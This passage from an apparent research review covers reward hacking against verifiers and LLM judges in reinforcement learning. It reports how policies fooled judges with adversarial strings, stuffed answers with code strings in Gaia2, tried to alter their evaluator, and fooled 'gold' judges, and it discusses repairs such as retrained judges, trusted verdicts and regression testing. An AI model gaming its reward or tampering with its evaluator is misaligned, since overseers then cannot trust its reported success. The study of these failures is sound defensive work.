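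The biography experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B included a version in which the validator's verdicts were random.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Random validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than the updated one. Wu and colleagues call this gain superficial because it came partly from the generator writing fewer facts. Which result is better depends on whether the reader prefers more information or fewer mistakes. When the verdicts were random, the generator finished slightly below where it started. The critic chooses what to check, but the validator decides whether the critic is right, so updating the critic can't make up for a bad validator.

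### Repairs after a failure

A developer can also wait for a failure and then fix its cause. Researchers tried this in the study where five of ten training runs collapsed against the same model judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the researchers searched for short strings that made the judge approve wrong answers, then trained it to reject them. Over ten runs, the mean number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The mean probably fell further because a few collapsed runs had produced most of the false positives. Across two datasets, the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused.

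The retrained judges could still be fooled. When the researchers repeated the search on them, they found new strings that worked between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The policies in these training runs evidently didn't exploit such strings enough to collapse, but they might have in longer runs. The training results also cover only one pairing of policy and judge.

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report a verifier repair that seems to have needed only one round. Gaia2 tests agents in a simulated smartphone with apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with the actions in a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's identifier and uses a language model to judge free text.

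When the researchers used this verifier for reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. It filled that message with increasingly complicated strings of code, which led the language model to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a general check on the style of the message. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but give no figures and don't say how long those experiments ran.

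The Gaia2 verifier's verdicts agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. A language model judging without the exact checks agreed on 72%, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. These figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 0.5% for the Gaia2 verifier and 33% for the language model alone. But a fixed set of attempts can't reveal a trick like the strings of code unless some of the attempts contain it.

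### Occasional verdicts from a trusted verifier

Another option is to leave the flawed verifier unchanged and use a trusted one in its place at regular intervals, but this can require many trusted verdicts. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, preventing a collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step, which amounts to 64,000 trusted verdicts over a run of 500 steps with 256 outputs each. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step would need only 12,800, but it slowed the collapse only a little.

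The trusted verdicts mostly didn't stop the policy from using the phrase or format that triggered the flawed verifier's error. The policy learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the flawed verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Once that verifier accepted everything, the policy learned nothing from the steps that used it, and further learning came from the steps that used the trusted one.

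The experiment used trusted verdicts only as rewards, but a developer could also read them. If the flawed verifier accepts everything that contains "python", a few dozen disagreements between the two verifiers would probably reveal the pattern, and the developer could correct the flaw. This might take far fewer trusted verdicts than using them to outweigh the flawed rewards throughout training. A flaw without such an obvious sign would be harder to find.

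### Testing a verifier that keeps changing

If the policy and the verifier both change in a round, a single error rate per round can't show which change caused the rate to differ. Suppose a developer collects wrong outputs from the policy before and after a round and runs both versions of the verifier on them. The table gives invented false positive rates for this example.

| | Outputs from before the round | Outputs from after the round |
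|---|---|---|
| Old verifier | 10% | 15% |
| Revised verifier | 2% | 6% |

Revising the verifier cut its error rate on the old outputs from 10% to 2%, and further training then tripled the rate to 6%. A developer who compared only the old verifier on the old outputs with the revised verifier on the new ones would see a fall from 10% to 6% and think the repair had been moderately successful. The full table needs no more labels than that comparison, because whether an output is correct doesn't depend on which verifier scores it.

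The developer should also keep every output the verifier wrongly accepted and run each new version of the verifier on all of them. This practice, which software developers call regression testing, guards against new repairs that undo old ones and policies that return to an exploit they had given up. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that tried to alter their evaluator, failed, stopped trying and later succeeded, most readily when honest work earned little reward.

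Testing a repaired verifier only on old failures can't show whether it has started to reject correct outputs. Adding a check that outputs must pass never raises the false positive rate and never lowers the false negative rate. If each of ten repairs rejects 2% of the correct outputs that passed the earlier checks, the ten together reject 18%. When Rajan tried to repair test suites with tests written by a language model, most of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference fix. The Qwen monitor would make an equivalent error if it penalised an agent that read the project's history for an ordinary reason.

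Froger and colleagues test for both kinds of error by altering a correct sequence of actions, sometimes in ways that keep it correct and sometimes in ways that don't, and checking that the verifier's verdict changes only when it should. Reporting the effect on honest success alongside the effect on cheating is also useful. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers tightened the graders for a set of tool-use tasks, the rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% and the success rate did not change.

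Revising a verifier may make it worse overall. In *The Verification Horizon*, a model judges whole code repositories, and the team rewrote its instructions several times to stop behavior such as fixing the code before grading it. In the published comparison, the judge picked the best candidate on 57.9% of tasks with the first version and 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth version, with longer lists of forbidden commands, scored 59.6%. Some of that drop may be chance, because the set has only 104 tasks and the judge's rank correlation with test results was almost the same for both versions (0.473 and 0.471). The team also used these tasks to choose the fourth version, which probably makes its 67.4% a little too high.

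Some reviewers should have no influence on training, even indirectly. If a reviewer finds a failure and the developer repairs the verifier in response, the policy will train on a verifier that reflects that reviewer's judgement. After enough rounds, the policy may learn what the reviewer overlooks. The developer therefore needs one reviewer to find failures and another, whose verdicts never lead to a repair, to measure how much is still wrong. The reviewing agent in the Qwen loop finds failures, but the main text doesn't mention a separate reviewer who measures what is still wrong.

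### Who checks the updates

The obvious objection is that the loop only moves trust from the verifier to whoever decides which accepted outputs are wrong. If that reviewer can't detect a certain kind of error, no update will remove it. Updates may even make such errors more common, because they block the errors the reviewer can detect and leave the rest as the easiest way to earn reward. The random validator in RLAC is an extreme case of a reviewer that can't detect errors.

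There is evidence that policies can fool the reviewer too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained against judges that reason before answering also fooled the "gold" judge that was supposed to measure true quality. Their outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Having the verifier change along with the policy doesn't seem to be enough either. Some methods reward a policy for its own confidence in an answer. The policy exploited this reward at around step 100 when the confidence came from a frozen copy of the model. Training remained stable for 150 steps when the current policy supplied the confidence, but longer runs in other studies collapsed.

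Defenders of the loop can reply that checking updates is easier than scoring every output. The reviewer gives far fewer verdicts, so it can be a person, or a program too slow to use throughout training. Some results suggest that limited outside checking can be very effective. In one method, the policy's most common answer to a mathematics problem counts as correct only if a program can prove it in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the true answers. The pipeline that translated answers into Lean and proved them was imperfect, with a precision of 84.5%.

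An inaccurate verifier can still help if the developer uses it carefully. In another study, only 25% to 39% of the answers a verifier approved were correct, but giving those answers extra weight in the policy's majority vote improved training for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers the verifier rejected made training worse.

These successes come from mathematics, where the correctness of a proof or calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The checks are also not very sparse, since the Lean method tries to check an answer to every problem. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier at one step in ten did not prevent a collapse. Occasional checks are more likely to be enough when the errors are mild or when the developer can target the checks at them.

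Most software can't be proved to do what the user wanted, but users do react to what they get. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 working sessions between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' replies. Excluding the messages that first described the task, 20.0% of the replies were negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral. A model trained on these labels scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The reactions come from people outside the training loop, although a model still has to interpret them. So far the team has used the reactions only after the fact, and it leaves for future work a judge that is regularly updated to keep up with the policy.
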